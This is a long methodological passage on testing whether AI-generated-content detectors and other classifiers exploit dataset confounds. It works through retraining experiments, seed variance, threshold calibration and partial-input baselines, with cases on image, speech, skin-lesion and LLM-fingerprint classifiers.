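Even the use of a shortcut can vary between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues trained language models to rate how similar two sentences were, and all of them did about equally well. But one model's ratings closely followed the share of women in different occupations, while another's followed it much less closely. In a retraining test, the same recipe may therefore produce a model that uses a shortcut in some runs and not in others.

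Detectors show the same pattern, though to very different degrees. In *Energy-Based Constraint Networks* (2026), a deepfake detector's AUROC had a standard deviation across five seeds of 0.001 to 0.005 on the kinds of fakes it had trained on, and 0.019 on an unfamiliar dataset. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026) reports a more extreme case in speech. In one run, a small addition to the training objective seemed to reduce a detector's average equal error rate over five datasets from 34.9% to 30.7%. With another seed, the same recipe had an error rate of 57.5%, worse than random guessing. Three runs without the addition had agreed to within 0.2 percentage points, which made the recipe with the addition look far more stable than it was.

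Some detectors do seem stable. In *Unleashing Vision-Language Semantics for Deepfake Video Detection* (2026), AUROC varied by no more than 1.2 percentage points across three seeds on any of five test sets, but three runs are too few to be sure. For one of Wang's measures, average precision on medium-sized objects, the standard deviation was 0.003 over the first three seeds and 0.025 over all five.

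It can also help to separate variation caused by the choice of data from variation caused by the training seed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small classifiers to detect lies from a language model's replies and internal activations. They combined eight random selections of the data with eight training seeds, for 64 runs per condition. A retraining test could use a smaller grid of this kind to show which source affects its results more. Some of the paper's graphs show only the best of the 64 runs on the test set, which overstates typical performance. The average and spread of all the runs are more informative for comparing arms.

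### A worked example: the grape disease detector

The grape model is an object detector. It draws boxes around parts of an image and labels each box with one of six diseases. Wang noticed that the human annotators had usually boxed the whole leaf for mosaic virus, but only the damaged spots for the other diseases. The median mosaic box covered 43% of the image, compared with 0.6% to 8% for the others. Mosaic virus also had the fewest test examples and the highest average precision, so Wang suspected that the model was using box size as a shortcut.

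To test this, Wang ran the detector on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants. None of the photographs contained grapes, so every box the detector drew was a false alarm. Mosaic virus accounted for 59% of the false boxes but only 4.9% of the boxes in the training data.

Wang decided before the first retraining experiment that box size would count as having a causal role if mosaic virus became appreciably less over-represented among the false alarms once its training boxes were smaller. A number in place of "appreciably" would have made this criterion stricter.

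The main variant, called "shrink", reduced every mosaic box to the central quarter of its area. The images, number of boxes, labels and hyperparameters all stayed the same. A second variant, "drop", removed the mosaic boxes altogether. Some images contained no other boxes, so this also cut the training set from 2,631 to 2,354 images. Wang recognised that this confounded the removal of the disease with a smaller dataset, and treated the result only as supporting evidence. A control trained on 2,354 randomly chosen images would have measured the effect of the smaller dataset. Two further variants changed the boxes of other diseases.

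| Training data | Training images | False mosaic boxes | All false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,631 | 5,379 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic boxes shrunk | 2,631 | 1,805 | 5,971 |
| Mosaic boxes dropped | 2,354 | 0 | 7,056 |
| Grey mould boxes shrunk | 2,631 | about 2,990 | 3,956 |
| Black rot boxes enlarged | 2,631 | 3,718 | about 7,430 |

Shrinking the mosaic boxes reduced false mosaic alarms by 66%. On the grape test images, average precision for mosaic virus fell from 0.76 to 0.46, while average precision for the other five diseases changed by less than it had varied between seeds. The fall in precision is hard to interpret because Wang had to shrink the mosaic boxes in the test set too, and smaller boxes are harder to match. Wang argues that this added difficulty can't explain the drop in false alarms. But the count includes only boxes above a fixed confidence threshold, so a detector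 that had become less confident about mosaic virus in general would also produce fewer false alarms. Counting the real cases that still passed the threshold would have helped to separate these explanations.

In the variant with smaller grey mould boxes, which was meant as a placebo, false grey mould alarms fell by 84%. Wang concluded that the effect was specific to the disease whose boxes had changed, but false mosaic alarms also fell by 44%, even though the mosaic boxes were unchanged. A placebo should change something irrelevant, but grey mould had the second largest boxes and the second most false alarms, so its box size was probably relevant.

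The last variant tested the idea in the opposite direction. Wang replaced all the black rot boxes in each image with one box around them, about as large as the mosaic boxes. If black rot then received more than 10% of the false alarms and mosaic virus received markedly fewer than before, the result would support the idea that box size determines which disease receives them. A black rot share below 2%, with mosaic virus unchanged, would count against it. Black rot received none, and mosaic virus still received half. Wang concluded that box size affects how strong the shortcut is but not which disease receives the false alarms, and that the reason they go to mosaic virus is still unknown.

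The second half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for this dataset. The first half is plausible, but Wang trained each variant only once. Wang used the five baseline seeds to measure how much average precision varied on grape images, not how much the number of false alarms varied on other crops. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on unfamiliar data often vary more. A 66% drop may well be larger than the variation between seeds, but without that measurement, the 44% drop in the placebo is hard to interpret.

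### Training the old weights further

Researchers can also continue training the finished detector on examples that contradict the shortcut, instead of retraining it from scratch. Park and colleagues did this with ChatGPT answers to varied prompts. This takes less compute and needs only the released weights and some suitable data, but it tests something different.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. To plant a shortcut, they then continued the training with a faint patch in the corner of every automobile picture. They measured how much the network relied on the patch by adding it to 9,000 test pictures of other things and calculating the share of predictions that changed. This share, which they call shortcut sensitivity, rose from 0.012 before training with the patch to 0.335 afterwards.

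They then trained the network further with 50 selected pictures, mixed with a larger sample of other training pictures. About half of the 50 showed other things with the patch, correctly labeled, and the rest showed automobiles without it. A matched control used the same 50 pictures with no patches. The counterexamples reduced the sensitivity by 0.234, to about 0.101, while the control reduced it by only 0.087. The counterexamples did better than the control in all five networks tested, each trained with a different seed. More than a third of the improvement also occurred in the control, so the counterexamples can't be credited with all of it.

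Even with 200 selected pictures, the sensitivity remained at about 0.06, several times higher than before the network had seen the patch. Some reliance may have survived in the old weights, or the extra training may have been too short to remove it. Retraining from the original starting weights avoids this ambiguity because the new detector never learns the patch. If the new detector still relied on a supposedly removed confound, the experimenter would look for traces of it in the variant or the pretrained backbone.

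## Reading the scores

A retraining test with two training sets and two test sets produces four scores, which are easiest to compare in a grid.

### Four scores and three differences

Let A be the original training set and B the variant, and let a and b be the matching test sets. S(A,b) is the score of a detector trained on A and tested on b. In the file format example, the photographs in A and a are JPEGs and the generated images are PNGs, while all the images in B and b have the same compression. The accuracies below are invented.

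| | Tested on a | Tested on b |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 95 | 62 |
| Trained on B | 87 | 88 |

Three differences summarise the grid:

- The frozen drop, S(A,a) − S(A,b), is what the original detector loses when only the test images change. Here it is 95 − 62 = 33 points.
- The recovery, S(B,b) − S(A,b), is what retraining wins back on the variant test set. Here it is 88 − 62 = 26 points.
- The remaining gap, S(A,a) − S(B,b), is the difference between each detector's score on its own kind of data. Here it is 95 − 88 = 7 points.

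The gap always equals the drop minus the recovery, because S(A,b) cancels out:

[S(A,a) − S(A,b)] − [S(B,b) − S(A,b)] = S(A,a) − S(B,b)

In the example, 33 − 26 = 7. For measures where lower is better, such as the equal error rate, each subtraction is reversed.

The drop shows that the original detector's accuracy depends on something the variant changed. Retraining brings accuracy back up to 88%, so the variant images still contain enough evidence to reach that score, and missing evidence can't explain most of the drop. The retrained detector also scores about the same on a and b, as expected if it doesn't use file format.

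The gap in scores is easy to misread because it reflects both the loss of the confound and any damage from the processing. It can also be small even if the original detector relied heavily on the confound, because the retrained detector may use other features instead.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use the same arithmetic for language models tested on unfamiliar subject matter, such as airline reviews after training on book reviews. Suppose a model scores 90 on familiar material and 75 on new material. They call this 15-point loss the source drop. If a model trained on the new material scores only 80 on it, then 10 of the 15 points are lost because the new material is harder (the in-domain difference), and the other 5 because it was unfamiliar to the first model (the target drop). Across more than 14,000 such changes of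 subject, they found that harder material could often explain a large source drop.

### Changing one score at a time

The next table changes one score in the invented grid at a time and leaves the other three alone.

| Changed score | Drop, recovery, gap | What it supports | Rival explanations | What can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(A,b) = 94 (no frozen drop) | 1, −6, 7 | The original detector manages without the confound | The confound is still in b; a second confound replaces it; noise hides a drop | A small classifier trained on the suspected property; a test set with the confound reversed; more seeds |
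| S(B,b) = 63 (no recovery) | 33, 1, 32 | The confound was most of the usable evidence | Processing destroyed the target signal; the old settings don't suit B | S(B,a); the same processing on a dataset without the confound; a new search for settings |
| S(B,b) = 95 (full recovery) | 33, 33, 0 | B contains enough other evidence for this recipe | The new detector uses a second confound; the old one failed only because b was unfamiliar; noise hides a gap | An external test set; a reversed test set; more seeds |
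| S(B,a) = 60 (new detector does badly on a) | 33, 26, 7 | The new detector's features depend on the processing | Unprocessed images are unfamiliar; processing left a new mark; the threshold no longer fits | Error rates for each class; a test set with neither class processed; AUROC |

In the first row, the negative recovery means the retrained detector does worse on b than the original one. The reason may be that b is a poorer training set, perhaps because it is smaller. A size-matched control can test whether size is the cause. Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) reported a similar result in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*. They removed silence from recordings, and two statistical detectors did worse on the trimmed test recordings after retraining than before.

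When there is no recovery, S(B,a) can help explain why. If it is still 87, the retrained detector has learned features that work on the original images, so the processing has probably weakened those features in b. If S(B,a) is also around 60, the detector has learned little, and the experimenter needs the second dataset to tell whether the processing destroyed the evidence or there was little to begin with.

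Recovery can also vary between kinds of test example. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that retraining speech detectors on audio without silence helped much more with synthesis methods from the training data than with new ones.

None of the three differences includes S(B,a), so they stay the same in the last row even though the retrained detector fails on the original images. If it fails because it has never seen an uncompressed image, most of its errors should be on the generated images, since the photographs in a are JPEGs. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by compressing every PNG file before scoring the retrained detectors.

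### Shortcut, unfamiliar input or lost evidence

A large drop followed by a good recovery after retraining could mean that the original detector relied on a shortcut. It could also mean that the detector used the right evidence but failed on unfamiliar inputs. Its training data contained no compressed generated images, while the retrained detector's data contained many, so retraining would help in either case.

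A test set that reverses the confound, here with compressed generated images and uncompressed photographs, can distinguish these explanations. Unfamiliar inputs and lost evidence usually make a detector guess more, and guessing gives 50% accuracy when the classes are the same size. A detector that relies on file format would get most answers wrong. If the original detector scored 20% on the reversed set, unfamiliarity alone would be an unlikely explanation.

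The photographs in such a test set must never have been compressed, since compression can't be undone. Grommelt and colleagues used uncompressed photographs of faces for a related check. They had found that compression made their detectors classify generated images as real, but this might have been because compression destroyed the generators' traces. So they compressed the real photographs, which contain no such traces. One detector's accuracy on them rose from 80% to 95% with light compression and to 100% with heavy compression.

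This shows that compression itself shifts that detector's scores towards "real". It doesn't quite prove that the detector responds to JPEG artifacts. A detector that relies on fine patterns left by generators might find similar patterns in some uncompressed photographs, and compression would remove those too.

Rubio and colleagues compare detectors with different training to distinguish reliance on a shortcut from trouble with unfamiliar inputs. They reason that an unfamiliar telephone codec should harm all the detectors about equally, while a change to a shortcut should mainly harm those that had a chance to learn it. They measured the relative rise in detection cost, a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. The GSM codec raised it by 81% for a detector with standard training and by 68% for one whose training included randomly trimmed silences, among other changes. Adding silence to the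 start of the synthetic recordings raised it by 6,373% and 49%, respectively.

The contrast is less dramatic in absolute terms. The first detector's cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26, and the second's rose from 0.203 to about 0.30. The first detector still worsened more, but its percentage increase is huge mostly because its starting cost was tiny, so ratios like these are hard to judge without the raw scores. The codec figures come from a different test set, on which both detectors started with much higher costs.

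The result can also depend on which class the experimenter alters. Removing low frequencies from both classes harmed all five of Rubio and colleagues' detectors, but when the researchers filtered only the synthetic recordings, three of the five did better than they had with both classes filtered. The filtering probably made the synthetic recordings look more synthetic to those three detectors, which would hide the loss of useful evidence.

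### What an external test set adds

Test sets a and b come from the same collection, so they share any confound that nobody has thought of. An external test set comes from other people, who used different sources and software. If the original detector scores 64% on it and the retrained detector scores 80%, removing the difference in file format has probably taught the detector features that also work outside the original collection. If the retrained detector scores only 65%, much of its 26-point recovery on b may depend on something specific to that collection.

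The external images may also be harder to classify. Training another detector on part of the external data and testing it on the rest would show how well the same training recipe can do on those images. Calderon and colleagues recommend this comparison.

An external test set is less useful if it also contains the suspected confound. Grommelt and colleagues compared six datasets of real and generated images. In all six, the photographs were wholly or mostly JPEG-compressed and the generated images were PNG files. A detector that relies on compression could therefore do well on several of these datasets and seem to generalise.

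The mix of examples in a test set also affects scores, especially when the experimenter builds the set by selection. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) sorted images in *REALIS*, a large collection of real and generated images, into five groups by how much visual noise they contained. The detectors' average AUROC rose from 0.73 in the least noisy group to 0.81 in the noisiest, almost entirely because the mix of generators differed between groups. When every generator counted equally, AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781 in all the groups.

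### How large a difference has to be

Scores vary between seeds, so each difference needs an estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the experimenter trains five detectors on A and five on B, and the scores in each arm have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(2²/5 + 2²/5) = √1.6 ≈ 1.3 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors, or about 2.9 points, on either side of the estimate. The multiplier 2.31 is the t-distribution value for eight degrees of freedom (ten runs minus two estimated averages). If the scores in the invented grid are averages of this kind, the interval is about 23 to 29 points for the 26-point recovery and about 4 to 10 points for the 7-point gap.

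A gap of 2 points would have an interval from −0.9 to 4.9. This is compatible with both no gap and a gap of almost 5 points, so it wouldn't establish full recovery. When planning the experiment, researchers should specify how small a gap counts as negligible, and the whole interval should lie within that limit.

Ten seeds per arm would narrow the interval to about ±1.9. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide to comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, gives an example in which five runs of each algorithm show no significant difference but ten show a clear one.

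Equal standard deviations are often a poor assumption because detectors tend to vary more on altered data. If the standard deviation is 1 point in one arm and 4 in the other, the standard error of the difference with five seeds each is about 1.8 points. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, then gives an interval of about ±4.9 points.

The frozen drop needs a different calculation, because S(A,a) and S(A,b) come from the same trained detectors. The experimenter subtracts the two scores for each seed and computes the interval from the five resulting drops. If these have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval is about ±2.5 points.

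None of these intervals accounts for the limited number of test images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 88%, the choice of images alone gives the score a standard error of about 1 point, and training with more seeds doesn't reduce it. Testing both detectors on the same images cancels some of this error in the difference between their scores. To account for variation from both seeds and test images, an experimenter can repeatedly resample the training runs and the images with replacement, recalculating the difference each time.

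### When the threshold is the problem

A detector's accuracy can collapse even when its scores still separate the classes well. Suppose a detector adds 3 points to an image's score if the image has no compression marks and 2 points if it has generator traces. On the original test set, every generated image scores 5 and every photograph scores 0, so a threshold of 2.5 gives perfect accuracy.

On the variant, where all the images have compression marks, the generated images score 2 and the photographs still score 0. Every generated image now falls below the threshold, so accuracy drops to 50%. But the detector's AUROC is still 1, and a threshold of 1 would restore perfect accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that the detector learned only file format.

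The high AUROC on b shows that the detector has learned to use generator traces, but it can't show whether the detector also uses compression, because every image in b has the same compression. On the reversed test set, the compressed generated images would score 2 and the uncompressed photographs 3, so AUROC would be 0. The detector uses both features, and compression has the larger weight.

Real detectors also lose accuracy this way. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) left the weights of published image detectors unchanged and used 100 labelled images from the test data to choose new thresholds. On GenImage, which has images from eight generators, the average accuracy of one detector, RINE, rose from 81.8% to 97.9%. RINE's accuracy on images from GLIDE, a generator absent from its training data, rose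 from 53.2% to 97.3%.

A new threshold doesn't always help. For another detector, CNNSpot, it raised accuracy on images from the generator VQDM only from 50.2% to 51.2%. Both detectors seemed to do no better than chance at the usual threshold, but only RINE's scores separated the classes.

A poorly placed decision threshold can also exaggerate the drop in accuracy when a detector is tested on altered images without retraining. When Yang and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 90 to the test images, the average accuracy of a detector called Fusing fell by about 8 points, from 68.9% to 61.0%. With thresholds fitted to the test data, it fell by about 1 point, from 78.4% to 77.2%.

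They explain the effect with Bayes' theorem. If a detector's raw output f(x) is the log of the odds that an image is generated, the natural threshold is 0. Suppose the photographs and the proportions of the two classes stay the same, but the generated images change. The best rule is then to call an image generated when f(x) + Δ(x) > 0, where

Δ(x) = log [p_test(x | generated) / p_train(x | generated)]

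If Δ(x) equals c for every new generated image, moving the threshold to −c corrects the problem. Strictly, a constant Δ would require the new images to be a subset of the kind seen in training, which a new generator is unlikely to produce, so the measured improvements are better evidence than the derivation.

Error rates for each class make threshold problems easier to spot. In the invented grid, an accuracy of 62% on b could mean that the detector correctly classifies 62% of each class, or that it correctly classifies 98% of the photographs and 26% of the generated images. The second result would fit a detector that treats compression as a sign of a real photograph, or one whose threshold is too high for the new images.

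Gushchin and colleagues fine-tuned a detector called LASTED on their own data. On their hardest images it had an AUROC of 0.81, but at a threshold of 0.5 it detected only 12% of the generated images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of the real ones. With equal numbers of real and generated images, its accuracy would be about 56%. Another detector, Effort, had the opposite problem, wrongly flagging 59% of the real images in the same set.

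Choosing the threshold on the test data would make a detector look better than it is. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated music, uses separate calibration data to pick the threshold that catches the most AI-generated tracks while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of human-made ones. It keeps this threshold fixed for the test, and separately reports AUROC and the results at a threshold of 0.5.

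In a retraining test, the experimenter can use the same rule to set each detector's threshold twice, once with calibration images like those in variant a and once with images like those in variant b. If the second threshold removes most of the original detector's drop in score on b without retraining, that detector can still separate the classes in b, and its old threshold caused most of the drop.

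## Training on what remains when the expected evidence is removed

Most of the variants so far remove a suspected confound, but an experimenter can also remove the target signal and keep everything else. If a new detector trained and tested on what remains still beats chance, something other than the expected evidence predicts the label.

Training a detector on what remains after the expected evidence is removed tests whether the remainder is sufficient for a good score. This can give a different result from an ordinary ablation, which tests whether a property is necessary. Suppose PNG format and clear generator traces each appear in every generated image in a dataset and in no real one. A detector can then score perfectly using either property alone, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

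Language researchers call a model trained this way a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes four steps: choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set. Such models can answer many questions about a picture without the picture. Retraining isn't always needed, since *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that large language models given only a few examples do well on multiple-choice tests with the questions removed.

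The test is easiest when the target signal, such as a lesion in a photograph, has a known location. Speech researchers can train a classifier on the length of the silences alone. Generator traces are harder to isolate because they can be anywhere in an image.

### Skin lesion classifiers without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) tested networks that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from two kinds of benign growth. They used 2,594 close-up photographs from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, and 872 from the Atlas, a teaching resource for doctors.

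They made three reduced versions of the images. In the first, they blacked out the lesion, leaving its silhouette on the surrounding skin. In the second, they hid the outline too, under a black rectangle. The size of the rectangle still showed roughly how large the lesion was, which doctors also consider. So in the third, they made every rectangle at least 250 pixels wide and high, covering at least about 70% of each 299-by-299-pixel image.

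They trained the same pretrained network, Inception-v4, on each version with the same settings. Every run lasted 60 epochs and used no validation set, so the choice of stopping point couldn't favour one version. The scores below are averages of ten runs from a follow-up by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* For the last two columns, the follow-up also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image, giving every image the same background.

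| Images (AUROC) | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas | ISIC, standard background | Atlas, standard background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact lesion | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Rectangle over lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Larger rectangle | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

With most of the picture covered, the network still scored 0.711. As a check, the researchers trained and tested it on blank images, and it scored 0.50. They also point out that 157 German dermatologists averaged 0.67 in an earlier study, but the comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images.

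The score hardly changed when the test images came from the Atlas instead of ISIC. Because the lesion was hidden, this is not the evidence of general learning that it would normally be. The researchers suspect that the two collections share a bias, which would make the Atlas a poor external test set for detecting that bias.

The larger rectangles probably didn't hide everything about the lesion. They were centred on it, and a lesion too big for the standard rectangle got a bigger one, so the black area revealed the lesion's position and sometimes its size. With standard backgrounds and the larger rectangle, the images seem to have contained only a shared background and a black shape, yet the network scored 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the Atlas. Some of the 0.711 therefore probably came from the rectangles, which makes this another case of a mask revealing information about the label.

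The top row of the table is an ordinary ablation. Standardising the background while leaving the lesion intact reduced the ISIC score only from 0.863 to 0.815, even though the background and the rectangles together were enough for a score of 0.711.

### Looking for the cause and trying to remove it

For the follow-up, the researchers labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand in both collections: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin. None had more than a modest correlation with the diagnosis. The result may come from many weak correlations added together, or from something people can't see, such as small differences between cameras, which the researchers think is more likely. A small classifier trained on all seven labels together would have shown how far the visible artefacts could explain the result.

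They then tried to remove the bias. To measure any improvement, they split the images into a training set in which the artefacts strongly predicted the diagnosis and a "trap" test set in which the correlations were reversed. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 0.447 on the trap set, slightly worse than guessing.

The debiasing method, Learning Not to Learn, trains extra classifiers to recognise each artefact from the network's internal features, while adjusting those features to make the classifiers fail. It raised the trap score to 0.514, which is still about chance. Standardising the backgrounds did better, at 0.624, although hair, rulers and bubbles often lie on top of the lesion and so remain in the image. The ranking reversed on the ordinary Atlas close-ups, where debiasing raised the score from 0.722 to 0.760 and standard backgrounds lowered it to 0.705.

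Bissoto and colleagues report their biggest improvement on ordinary clinical photographs, where the score rose from 0.634 to 0.701. But the lower score came from an Inception-v4 network without debiasing and the higher one from a much deeper ResNet-152 with it, so the architecture may account for some of the difference. When both networks were ResNet-18, the score rose only from 0.658 to 0.682, and the debiased runs had a standard deviation of 0.024.

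### Which collection an image came from

A lesion classifier is meant to rely on the lesion, which researchers can cover up. Zeng and colleagues studied a task with no equivalent signal, guessing which of three large collections an image came from. Ideally nothing would separate the collections, so every cue is comparable to what remains after the lesion is covered.

Object outlines and average colour were only two of the many versions they tested.

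| Version of the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
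| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The autoencoder reduces an image to a much smaller code and reconstructs it, which should weaken traces of JPEG compression and resizing. Accuracy fell by less than five points, so differences in file processing probably weren't the main cue available. A text classifier trained on the written descriptions, which contain no pixels, was still right about twice as often as guessing, so the collections evidently differ in what they show. One, taken from the photo site Flickr, has many outdoor scenes with people, while another has many product pictures on white backgrounds.

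The accuracies can't be added up or read as each property's share of the total, because the versions contain overlapping information. An outline, for example, often reveals what an object is. The researchers tested for overlap by giving a network two versions of each image at once. In these runs, labelled boxes alone gave 61.5% accuracy and outlines alone gave 73.1%. The two together also gave 73.1%, so the boxes added nothing to the outlines. Boxes and shuffled pixels together gave 68.9%, well above either alone, so they must contain partly different information.

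To test whether memorisation of training images could explain some of these results, Zeng and colleagues drew three fake "collections" from a single real one and trained large networks to tell them apart. The networks could memorise small training sets perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was 33%, the level expected from guessing. This is a useful control for any test of what remains after the expected evidence is removed, because it shows how accurate the networks are when the collections do not differ systematically.

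Other trained models produced many of the reduced versions, including the outlines and descriptions, and those models may have their own biases. A model trained on data resembling one of the collections might process that collection differently and create a new cue. Using smaller models for three of the versions changed accuracy by only about a percentage point, which is reassuring, but the models could still share a bias.

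### Which language model wrote a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did the same kind of experiment with text in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to several language models, collected 10,000 training texts and 1,000 validation texts from each, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. One group had five commercial chat systems from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other groups each had four smaller open models, either trained to follow instructions or left as base models, which only continue a text.

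| Version of the texts | Chat (5 models) | Instruction-trained (4) | Base (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| No special characters | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Also with words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Also with letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
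| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

For the chat models, neither removing punctuation, formatting and extra spaces nor shuffling the words made much difference. Word choice alone is therefore enough to identify most texts. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", and Claude often used "according to the text". But formatting alone, with every word replaced by a placeholder, was also enough to identify 73.1% of texts. A researcher who tested only one of these versions might have concluded that the features left in it were the whole explanation.

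Shuffling the letters destroyed most of the evidence, but the classifier's 39.1% accuracy was still nearly twice that of random guessing. Letter frequencies were similar across the models, so the classifier may have relied on something else that survives shuffling, such as text length.

GPT-4o mini did the rewriting. Sun and colleagues take the high accuracy on paraphrases and translations as a sign that meaning matters more than exact wording. The result fits that reading, but a paraphrase usually also keeps the length and order of points of the original, and perhaps its formatting. The summaries keep less of this, and accuracy on them was much lower. It's safer to say that the models differ in content or organisation as well as in vocabulary.

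All of these tests alter the text but not the models that wrote it. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, varied the models instead. Given text from six public models of about the same size but with different training data, a classifier identified the right model 85.0% of the time, where chance is 16.7%. They then trained their own models on identical data and repeated the test with three options, where chance is 33.3%. Accuracy was 55.6% when the models differed in size, 46.1% when they differed only in the random seed, and 39.9% when the training examples also came in the same order and only the starting weights differed.

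Most of what makes a model recognisable seems to come from its training data, but some of it comes from chance differences between training runs. These differences shrank with longer training. They could still matter for an AI-text detector whose AI examples all come from one model, because the detector could learn traces of that model along with general traits of machine writing.

### When the leftovers predict the label

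If a detector scores well after training on only the remaining input, that input contains evidence a detector could use, but a detector trained on the full input may rely on other evidence.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI, a language dataset in which each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for certain answers, so a model trained on the hypotheses alone was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on both sentences.

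To test whether the full model depended on the telltale words, the researchers took examples that a simpler model had got right and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. One hypothesis said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she was in a green field, and in the new one she was in the Sahara. Since the hypothesis stayed the same, a model that relied on it alone would usually have given the old answer.

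The full model got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right. It did worst, at 42%, on those whose answer changed from "leaves it open" to "implies", so the premise didn't always override the hypothesis. Still, the model clearly used both sentences, even though one would often have been enough to answer correctly in the original dataset. This test used the model without retraining it, on examples where the cue favored a wrong answer. The same approach can follow up any high score from a model trained only on what remains after the expected evidence is removed.

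The lesion networks also show how a model trained on the remaining evidence can differ from the original. The 2020 follow-up examined which images had similar internal features in each network. The network trained on intact images grouped together lesions of different sizes and in different positions, but size and position mattered much more in the networks trained with rectangles. The examples were hand-picked, so they only suggest that covering the lesion may have changed what the network learned from the rest of the image.

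### When they don't

A low score is no proof that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because a cue may work only in combination with something that the experimenter removed. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case from SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words determined the answer:

| Premise word | Hypothesis word B | Hypothesis word D | Hypothesis word F |
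|---|---|---|---|
| A | implies | leaves open | contradicts |
| C | contradicts | implies | leaves open |
| E | leaves open | contradicts | implies |

Each code word appears once with every answer, so on its own it provides 0 bits about the label. If the nine pairs are equally common, the two words together provide log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is enough to determine the label. If the examples contain only these code words, a model trained on either half of the input can do no better than chance, while a model trained on both halves can reach perfect accuracy without understanding any sentences.

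The same thing could happen in an image dataset where the photographs are either large JPEGs or small PNGs, and the generated images are either large PNGs or small JPEGs. Neither format nor size alone predicts the class, but a detector that used both could separate the classes perfectly.

Weaker versions of this occur in real data. Feng and colleagues trained a model on only the SNLI hypotheses and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so that one word eliminated about 15% of the remaining errors. In one example, the hypothesis was that a boy was crying, the added word was "camera", and the model correctly answered "contradicts", apparently because children facing a camera in the training data are usually smiling. A camera doesn't rule out crying, so this is a shortcut, and training on the hypothesis alone could not have revealed it.

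Experimenters can look for such combinations by testing leftovers in pairs, as Zeng and colleagues did, but they can't test every combination. A low score may also be due to a weak classifier. On the same intact texts from the base models, Sun and colleagues got 87.3% accuracy with their strongest text classifier and 66.0% with one built on BERT, an older language model. If the leftovers score near chance, it's worth repeating the test with a stronger classifier and, if possible, more training data.

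## Image and video detectors

The file format example in the earlier sections comes from GenImage, a public dataset of about 1.3 million real and 1.3 million generated images. Grommelt and colleagues suspected that file compression and image size were confounds in the dataset. They tested for both using frozen detectors, then retrained the detectors on data with the confounds removed.

### How the files differ

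The real images in GenImage are photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection of pictures from the web. They are JPEG files, mostly saved at quality 96 out of 100, and most measure between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. The generated images are PNG files, and each of the eight generators produces only one size: 128 pixels square for BigGAN, 256 for ADM, GLIDE and VQDM, 512 for Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and 1,024 for Midjourney.

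The standard GenImage detector resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size. A GLIDE image shrinks only slightly, from 256 pixels to 224, while a typical photograph shrinks to about half its width, so a detector could learn to recognise how strongly an image had been shrunk.

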